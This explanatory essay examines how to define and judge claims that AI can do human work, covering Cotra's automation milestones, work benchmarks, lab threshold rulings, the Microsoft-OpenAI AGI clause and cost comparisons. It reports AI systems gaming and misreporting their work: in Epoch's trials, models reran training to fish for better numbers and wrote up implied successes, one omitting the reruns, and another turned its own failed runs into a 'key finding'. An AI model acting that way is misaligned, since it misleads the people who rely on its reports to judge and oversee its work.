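Karnofsky's list of tasks from 2016 and Davidson's weights from 2020 give forecasters a fixed target. Counting the tasks people do at the time of judging is a better guide to whether they still have useful work, but those tasks change as workers shift towards what machines do badly and new tasks appear. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, likes the observation that many people now do narrow versions of work that would once have been classed as a scribe's or philosopher's and counted as less than 1% of all tasks.

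Suppose that by 2035 AI can do 60% of the tasks bookkeeping clerks did in 2025, but the remaining clerks have moved into advising clients, and AI can do only 30% of the tasks they do in 2035. The clause is then true only of the 2025 tasks.

Standards, like tasks, can change. One item in the survey was proving theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". If journals responded to AI by accepting only much deeper results, a system that met the 2023 standard would still count.

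With all six choices made, the bookkeeping clause might read: "At the end of 2028, an existing AI system can do at least half, by hours, of the work that US bookkeeping clerks did in 2025, at no more than their cost, after up to nine months of installation at a single firm, with up to one hour of human help for every ten hours of work, under the laws then in force, and ignoring clients' preference for a human." The wording is clumsy, and someone would still have to run a trial or convene a panel to find out whether it is true. But Ines and Tom could no longer disagree just because they had imagined different situations.

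### Cotra's test: take the humans away

Cotra has proposed a test that needs no list of tasks. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), also in Planned Obsolescence, she asks how far a sector's output would fall if every human in it disappeared and nobody replaced them. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but without people the tractors would stand idle and nothing would grow.

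A sector reaches *adequacy* when its output would no longer fall to zero if the humans left, even if the AIs could barely keep it going. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans, though people may still be much better than AI at important parts of the work. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left. This is already true of chess, where a human playing alongside a strong program can do no better than defer to it on every move.

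Suppose the bookkeepers of a small country can complete 60,000 sets of accounts a month without AI. The table shows how the sector changes as AI improves, with output in thousands of sets a month.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone | Change if the people leave | Change if the AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 | −100% | −40% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 6 | 60 | −95% | −50% |
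| Parity | 200 | 70 | 60 | −65% | −70% |
| Slowdown under 25% | 400 | 320 | 60 | −20% | −85% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 60 | +5% | −94% |

At parity the two losses add up to 135%. People alone would produce 60,000 sets and AI alone 70,000, or 130,000 in total, but together they produce 200,000. The extra 70,000 sets need both, so they disappear whichever side leaves, and adding the two losses counts them twice. They make up 35% of output, which is the excess over 100%. Farming is a more extreme case. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people. The losses would add up to 100% only if neither side made the other more productive or did work the other could have done.

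A simpler way to state parity is to compare what AI and people would each produce alone. Both losses are measured from the same joint output, so losing the AI reduces output more than losing the people exactly when AI alone would produce more. In the table, AI alone would produce 70,000 sets and people alone 60,000.

The row for a slowdown under 25% uses a threshold from Cotra's January 2026 forecasts. She defined near-full automation of AI research as the point when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, and gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2026. She called the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and later described the threshold as somewhat beyond parity. A sector would probably reach parity first, but not necessarily. If people alone could produce 90% of a sector's output and AI alone could produce 80%, losing the people would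 reduce output by 20% and losing the AI would reduce it by only 10%, so the sector would pass the 25% test but fail the parity test.

The parity test also needs a definition of losing the AI, since ordinary software has contained some AI for years. Redwood Research compares firing all the humans with going back to the AI of 2020. It gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and 26% for a much stricter milestone, at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. Because these probabilities are so close, Redwood Research seems to expect AI to move quickly from parity to the stricter milestone. Cotra likewise expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within about a year. Her dates differ more between sectors than between these two stages. According to Redwood Research, her median for parity is early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production,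 which includes chip factories and power stations.

People may not notice when a sector first reaches adequacy. Cotra thinks that if AI agents had to take over all AI research today, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not be completely shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still make slow progress over several years. To find out, a company would have to send its researchers home and see whether the agents kept making progress, and Cotra admits that no one would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

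Parity is hard to observe too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar milestone for software, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company faces this choice, and that either option would probably put it out of business, so imagining the results would not settle a dispute. One of the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That would be much easier to check but would measure how much AI the company buys, which is closer to an adoption clause.

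### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole world. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To do so, it would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build whatever robots it needed.

This milestone depends on what people have already built. If humans still did all the construction and repair of power plants, even a very capable AI might lose its electricity before it could make enough robots. Coinlive reported that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI, in which humanity disappears and the AI receives robot bodies. An AI that could run every factory on Earth, but had only ten thousand robots, would meet Buterin's definition but probably not Cotra's. Cotra sees the dependence on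 deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for the publication Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

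Lee doubts that robots are close to matching the human body. They lack the sense of touch to pick something up without crushing it, and a prototype may run for only an hour or two at a time and need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades. Cotra thinks intelligence is more likely than hardware to be the main limit on humanoid robots, as with self-driving cars. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fit machines with bigger knobs. Durability is therefore a harder problem for Cotra's forecast than dexterity.

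Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. His example is Starship. Six years earlier, he thought its delivery robots were about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't, though the company has grown a lot. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of adequate robots were doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, this would yield a total of about 10 million robots in ten years, which would supply the millions Cotra speaks of needing. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, which also fits Lee's 10 to 20 years. They differ on how many robots are needed and on when to start counting, because Lee does not think an adequate prototype exists yet. The calculation also assumes that no robots wear out, which Lee doubts.

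Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. Those people would have to be on site, for example in a Chilean mine or in the crawl space under a house. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could learn many such tasks together, as language models learned to code, converse and write essays around the same time. When she asked whether a few thousand people could keep an otherwise automated AI economy going, Lee said it would take far more, probably tens of millions.

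AI might also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then because it would be profitable, and thinks AI could work out the rest by experiment. Lee is not sure how profitable it would be, since replacing the staff might save wages without making the factories run much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that helped expand production would be valuable.

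Much of this disagreement would disappear under Buterin's wording, which assumes the AI has robot bodies. Cotra recalled Lee writing that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee's doubts about hands, repairs and the time needed to build millions of robots are reasons to expect a late date only if the definition requires the robots to exist already.

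Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if humanoid robots improved faster or slower than they expect, but they would interpret progress in specialised robots differently. If robotics advanced rapidly with few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still doing some essential part of the work. Cotra would count any automation of AI production, and wants someone to map the whole process and track how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

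## Deciding who judges the clause and on what evidence

Even if Ines and Tom agreed on every word of the long bookkeeping clause, someone would still have to rule on it. No statistical agency will publish the answer, so the ruling will depend on which evidence the judge accepts and what the judge stands to gain.

A judge can rule that AI can do the work after one convincing demonstration that a system does it reliably. A failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a particular system, set up in a particular way, could not do the work, and another company's model might have succeeded. A judge therefore has good grounds to rule "no" only if capable people have tried hard with the best systems available.

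### Benchmarks, paid work and whole jobs

The weakest evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A bookkeeping benchmark might consist of 500 invoices to match with payments. It is cheap to run and makes systems easy to compare, but a system that scores well may not do as well in a real office. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model for a benchmark as a school teaches to an exam.

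Paid work is better evidence, because a client thought it worth buying and the judge can compare the AI's version with a professional's. But it still leaves out the parts of a job that can't be supplied as files, such as phoning a supplier about a lost invoice or remembering that a certain customer always pays late.

A trial in which AI takes over a whole job is better still. A firm might hand its accounts to the system for three months and then ask an auditor to check the books. The trial would include vague instructions, interruptions and errors that surface only weeks later. But such trials are slow and expensive, so there will be few, and the firm that volunteers may have unusually tidy accounts. Its staff may also underrate the system if they fear for their jobs.

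In a study by Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues gave leading models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues' work. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task, so the 65% is not the share of the work they could do. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding.

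Hong and colleagues also dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Removing tasks that AI can already do makes sense if the aim is to track what is still hard for AI, but a test that excludes them will understate the share of a job that AI can do.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a test made from 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe starting with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removing those that did not suit a standard test. They excluded local photography because it needs physical work, search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end development because judges could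 not easily inspect it in a web browser. That left 43 categories, of which the finished index covers 23.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide whether it is at least as good, and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed checklists like Epoch's, but found that a design could satisfy every item on a list and still fall short of professional standards.

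In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupted files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, or drawings of a house that looked different from one view to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A judge who had tested only GPT-6 Astra would have put the best available performance at about half its actual level.

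### Why 41.3% is not the share of remote work that AI could do

The index leaves out much remote work. Besides the missing Upwork categories, it has no projects that involve dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. Suppose the kinds of work it covers make up half of all remote work, and AI can do 41.3% of that half. The index would then show only that AI can do somewhere between about 21% of all remote work, if it can do none of the other half, and about 71%, if it can do all of it.

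The automation rate is also a share of projects, not of hours or money. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total dollar value ($1,720 of $143,991). Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% could likewise represent a smaller or larger share of the hours, depending on which projects it passed.

Some features of the test make AI look less useful than it is. An agent that does nine tenths of every project scores zero, even though a freelancer who only had to finish the last tenth would save a lot of time. Humans might not score 100% either, since a second competent freelancer might fall short of the first on some projects. Other features make AI look more useful than it is. The researchers checked that every brief contained enough information to complete the work, but real clients are seldom that careful.

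The judging will also get harder. In 2025 the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost everything they saw was a failure. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement would now be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex, and suggested more experienced judges and longer inspections. Inspections averaged 11 minutes in 2025.

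The index is only indirect evidence for the bookkeeping clause, because it consists of separate commissioned projects, whereas a clerk looks after the same accounts month after month.

### Handing over a research project

In 2026 two groups tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's trial, in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a new way to improve a language model after its initial training, and to beat a strong existing method. Each received 3,000 hours on the processors used to train AI, but no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

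On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that violated the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better number, but their write-ups implied that they had succeeded. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. A judge who relied on these write-ups would have ruled wrongly, so someone has to check the work itself.

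Epoch then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, though it did not match the original result. Its score is weak evidence of whether it can invent anything. A test that depends on an unseen discovery stops working once the discovery is in models' training data, so a question that resolves in 2028 needs a test that nobody has published by then.

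*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used research that was still private. Researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, supplied their research questions but not their findings. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for experiments, and access to the open web. The same researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

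They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering without help, including faults on rented machines and hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement about what to investigate. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

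The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Anonymous peer review would avoid this, but Kirgis and colleagues consider it a weak test. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of being accepted by luck, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A judge who accepts peer review as evidence should therefore require the developer to disclose every submission.

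These trials are strong evidence about the systems they tested, but weaker evidence that AI could not do the work. They covered one invention and two papers, and the companies have since released better models. In both cases, the systems were also given a project rather than a whole job, since humans had already chosen the question. Choosing the question is a large part of what researchers do.

### When Microsoft's rights depended on AGI

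For several years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a clause about what AI could do. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its valuable commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too loosely for a contract on that scale.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more definite test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Taken literally, this is a feasibility clause, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists $100 billion in profits among the definitions that focus on economic effects. If OpenAI had to earn the money, accountants could check the total,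 but OpenAI might reach it years after its systems became capable of earning it. If the ability alone were enough, someone would have to judge a business forecast, including what customers would pay and what competitors would charge.

Profit is also a poor measure of what AI can do. Competition could keep a highly capable system's profits low, and a much less capable product might make $100 billion because a billion people liked it.

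OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither was a trustworthy judge. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the companies would go on sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

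The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI. But its job was to verify a declaration, so it was no safeguard if OpenAI reached AGI and had some reason not to declare it. The 2030 limit partly made up for this, because the research rights would expire even without a ruling.

OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have dropped the clause. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. Microsoft now has a licence through 2032 whatever OpenAI's systems can do. If the parties to a contract mainly need a date on which rights change hands, writing in that date is much easier than defining AGI.

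### Laboratories as judges of their own models

AI companies regularly judge whether their models can do the work of their own researchers, and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic surveyed its staff for the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's evaluations, one of the 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

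Anthropic ruled that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Everyday use is valuable evidence because it covers far more of the job than a benchmark does. But a model that falls short of a senior researcher might still be able to replace a junior one. It is also unclear how to interpret the survey, since one "yes" in 18 could come from an enthusiast or from the one person who had learned to use the model well.

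Later rulings have been similar. In July, OpenAI decided that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for the speed of progress, not the replacement of staff. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic has to observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI. This is close to an adoption clause, because a model that nobody used would not speed up progress. Only the words "or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met before the acceleration has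 happened.

METR has since examined these judgements with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

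A judge who mistook staff estimates of their own speed-up for the pace of progress could be wrong by a factor of six. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelvefold, and she explains how progress might still only double. Part of the progress comes from extra computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast for the total to double. In her simple model, finding those algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises her estimate to around ten.

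Other people cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing the faster pace, which is the hardest part of the threshold to establish.

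A company that rules "yes" may have to take expensive precautions and answer alarmed regulators, so if it errs, it will probably rule "yes" too late. The incentive can reverse when the company addresses investors, since a firm about to sell shares has good reason to warn buyers of anything that might go wrong. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Two months earlier, it had rated its model well below its human researchers. The two statements are compatible, because AI could double the pace of research without matching human researchers, but they leave very different impressions.

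The best safeguard is an outside evaluator who can see the internal evidence and publish a verdict without the developer's permission. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report (METR, 2026). In the Anthropic investigation, METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions had affected them. Readers still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, but METR has less to lose from a "yes" than Anthropic does.

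### Forecasting platforms

A forecasting platform has little stake in either answer, but it needs to resolve its questions promptly and without disputes, which favours evidence that is already public. One long-running Metaculus question asked when developers would announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system had to be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human, and to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A companion question on "weakly general" AI had easier requirements, such as being able to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

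Both questions could resolve "yes" without a demonstration if the developers credibly stated that their system could meet the criteria. Without this rule, the question could stay open for years after the answer was clear, because a laboratory with a very capable robot may have no interest in building model cars. But the rule also lets a company that wants attention help decide the question in its own favour. Epoch's trial shows the danger of accepting such statements, since the models' accounts of their own work were misleading even where they were not strictly false.

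Forecasting platforms can also inherit a laboratory's incentives when they ask people to predict the laboratory's own ruling. FutureSearch gives roughly a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that a model has crossed one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating machine-learning research. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither threshold as reached. The question is clear, but it is about what the company will report, so if a later model crossed a threshold and the company ruled that it had not, everyone who forecast "no" would still score well.

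For a question about ability, the platform should say in advance whether a developer's statement is enough and who will settle any dispute about it. That person should not have made a forecast on the question. Cotra marked her own predictions and called some of them unclear, but a forecaster with money or a reputation at stake would find it harder to be that candid.

### Adding a ruling to the bookkeeping clause

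Ines and Tom can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on the judge, the evidence, the deadline and the default before they make their forecasts.

The judge should have no stake in the answer and enough expertise to recognise bad bookkeeping. Ines and Tom might each choose an auditor, and those two could choose a third. None of the three should work for a company that sells AI or own shares in one.

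As evidence, the auditors could require three-month trials at ten firms, picked at random from those that volunteer. The auditors should compare the system's accounts with a human clerk's without knowing which are which, and the organisers should register every trial before it starts so that nobody can hide the failures. Benchmarks can help to decide which systems to try, but neither a benchmark score nor a developer's statement should decide whether the clause is met.

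The deadline has to allow time for testing. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months later. The bookkeeping clause covers systems that exist at the end of 2028, but it permits nine months of installation. With a three-month trial after that, the results would not be complete until the end of 2029, so the auditors might have until the end of March 2030 to decide, and a "yes" would still count for 2028.

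The default is the ruling that applies if nobody runs the trials. A default of "no" is simple, but it treats a lack of testing as a lack of ability, and anyone who wants a "no" can get it by refusing to cooperate. For an early warning, the default should lean towards "yes", because an unnecessary precaution usually does less harm than a missed danger. Anthropic's threshold leans this way by requiring only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI. Ines and Tom want to find out which of them forecasts better, and they can't learn that from an untested system, so they should cancel the question if there are no trials. Both should pay their share of the cost at the start, to stop the one who expects to lose from blocking the trials.

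## Testing whether AI does the work at human cost

The auditors' trials would show whether the system keeps accurate books, but the bookkeeping clause also requires it to do so "at no more than their cost". Two auditors who agree about every invoice could still disagree about whether the system meets the cost requirement if one counts only the price of the software and the other adds the hours people spend checking its work.

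### What the cost wordings leave open

A system that costs slightly more than a clerk probably meets Karnofsky's "in the same range" standard, though Karnofsky did not say how wide the range is. It fails both the "more cheaply" standard in the survey by Grace and colleagues and the "human cost or less" standard in a forecasting contest that Open Philanthropy ran. Those two standards differ only when the system costs exactly as much as the human. Under Cotra's and Davidson's "profitable" standard, even a system that is cheaper than a clerk could fail, for example if it annoyed customers.

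All these wordings are vague about what counts as human cost. Besides a clerk's wage, an employer pays for insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, multiplied US wages by about 1.45 to include such costs. By that estimate, a bookkeeping clerk on the median pay of $50,670 costs an employer about $73,400. At $60,000, an AI system would therefore cost more than the clerk's wage but less than the employer's total cost for the clerk.

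The result of a cost comparison also depends on which worker's wage is used. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, priced each task at the average time it takes multiplied by the median US hourly wage in the occupation. Half of the people in an occupation earn less than the median, so AI could match this price and still cost more than many of the workers it would replace.

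Wages differ far more between countries. A system that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than an American clerk but not than a clerk who earns $2. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether existing technology could credibly take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 tasks in 124 countries. The share of yes judgements ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. When the model considered local conditions instead of American ones, 43.2% of judgements changed from yes to no in low-income countries, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Wages are only one reason for the difference, since poorer countries also have fewer machines and digital records, and the study covers all automation, not only AI. Still, the results show that applying an American cost test to a definition that covers the world's jobs would be misleading.

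The result also depends on which year's wages are used. If pay rises by 3% a year, a task that costs $25 in human labor in 2025 will cost about $33.60 in 2035. A system that does the task for $30 in 2035 is then cheaper than a human at 2035 wages, but not at 2025 wages.

### The cost of one accepted task

The AI side of the comparison needs a formula, because the price of the software is only part of what a firm pays:

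**cost per accepted task = (price per attempt + human checking) ÷ acceptance rate + expected loss from errors + integration cost ÷ number of tasks**

A hypothetical firm reconciles bank records for thousands of small businesses. A clerk costs it $25 per set of records. An AI system charges $2 per attempt, and a person spends $5 worth of time checking each result and accepts 80% of them. The firm therefore needs 1.25 attempts on average, so each accepted result costs $8.75. One in a hundred accepted results contains a mistake that the checker missed and that costs $500 to fix, which adds $5 per set. Connecting the system to the firm's software and training the staff costs $200,000, which adds $4 per set over 50,000 sets. The total is $17.75 per set, compared with $25 for the clerk.

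A smaller firm with the same system and staff costs but only 5,000 tasks would have to add $40 per task for integration instead of $4. Its total would be $53.75 per task, more than twice the cost of a clerk. A judge who counted only the price of the attempts would put the cost at $2.50 for both firms.

| What the judge counts | Cost per accepted task | No more than $25? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the attempts only | $2.50 | Yes |
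| All costs, over 50,000 tasks | $17.75 | Yes |
| All costs, over 50,000 tasks, if a clerk does every task the AI fails at first | $21.00 | Yes |
| All costs, over 10,000 tasks | $33.75 | No |
| All costs, over 5,000 tasks | $53.75 | No |

The system breaks even at about 17,800 tasks. How many tasks it performs depends on how long it lasts as well as on the size of the firm. If the larger firm does 10,000 reconciliations a year and expects to use the system for five years, it can spread the $200,000 over 50,000 tasks. If it has to replace the system after one year, the cost rises to $33.75 per task and the system fails the test.

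Dividing by the acceptance rate follows the method of *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the expected cost of getting a correct answer from a language model with the cost of paying an expert. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The method works well when failures are random, so that each new attempt has the same 80% chance of success. But the system may fail on the same fifth of the records however often it tries, and then a person has to do them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who redoes the task whenever checking reveals an error. In the example, the firm would pay $7 for every attempt, plus $25 for each of the one in five tasks that a clerk has to do. That averages $12 per task instead of $8.75, which raises the total to $21.

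Human clerks also make mistakes, so a fair comparison includes theirs. If a clerk has a 0.4% chance of making the same $500 mistake, the true human cost is $27.

### Checking and mistakes

If the AI in the example were free, the cost would fall only from $17.75 to $15.25, because most of it comes from checking, errors and integration. A lower price for AI therefore has a limited effect on whether the system meets a cost condition.

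Real figures show a similar gap between the price of an attempt and the cost of finished work. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval said that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens when an expert reviews the model's work, asks it to try again if necessary, and does the task personally if the model keeps failing. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster under this process. If an expert reviewed everything, even a perfect version of GPT-5 could not have made the work more than 3.6 times faster, because the review takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a better model would leave less to redo, but the limit would remain unless reviewing became faster or people stopped doing it.

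*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives firms a reason to use AI without checking its work and let hidden risks build up. The bookkeeping firm would save $5 an attempt by not checking. But if a fifth of the unchecked results led to a $500 loss, the cost per task would rise to $102 before integration. Skipping the check saves money only if fewer than about 2.4% of unchecked results lead to such a loss. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, the firm would have to examine about 126 results and find no such mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

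Someone who wants a system to pass can make it look cheaper by checking its work less. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure instead of none. The experiment used AI reviewers, so it does not show how much people would cut their checking, but it does show why the auditors should measure the cost of checking and the error rate in the same trial. Otherwise a company could quote the cost of a quick check alongside the error rate of a careful one.

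The loss from an error is often the hardest number to estimate, so the auditors could report the loss at which their verdict would change. Excluding errors, the system costs $12.75 per task over 50,000 tasks, $12.25 less than the clerk's $25. With one extra error in every hundred tasks, it passes as long as an error costs less than $1,225. Lijo recommends a similar break-even figure, measured in minutes, because it lets readers use their own estimate of the loss from a mistake. A wrong figure in a small shop's accounts might cost $50 to fix, but one in a company's tax return could cost thousands.

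The cost of using AI also depends on whose costs are counted. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker can gain by handing a task to AI because it saves effort, while the employer loses because the results are worse. Depending on the law, customers or insurers may bear the cost of some errors instead. A firm deciding whether to buy a system needs to consider only its own costs, but a definition of transformative AI should count everyone's, because shifting the cost of errors to someone else doesn't reduce the total.

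### How many tasks share the fixed cost

The fixed cost of integration alone can decide the result, as it does for the smaller bookkeeping firm. Svanberg and colleagues studied this effect in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses that AI might be able to do, such as checking products for defects. For each task, they asked people familiar with it how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate, and compared this with the cost of the workers.

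Their opening example is a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off, so a camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year. In their main estimates, engineering a system costs about $1.77 million at the start, and maintaining it costs $243,000 a year. Even their cheapest version, with free data and free computing, costs $123,000 a year to maintain. Detecting spoiled food automatically may be technically possible, but it would cost the bakery far more than it saved.

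Only 23% of the pay for these visual tasks went to work that firms could have automated more cheaply by building their own systems. The share rose to 49% with the cheapest version of those systems, and to 88% if one system could do a given task for the whole country, because all employers would share the cost of building it. The AI is equally capable in all three cases, so an "at human cost" clause could be met for 23%, 49% or 88% of the same work, measured by pay.

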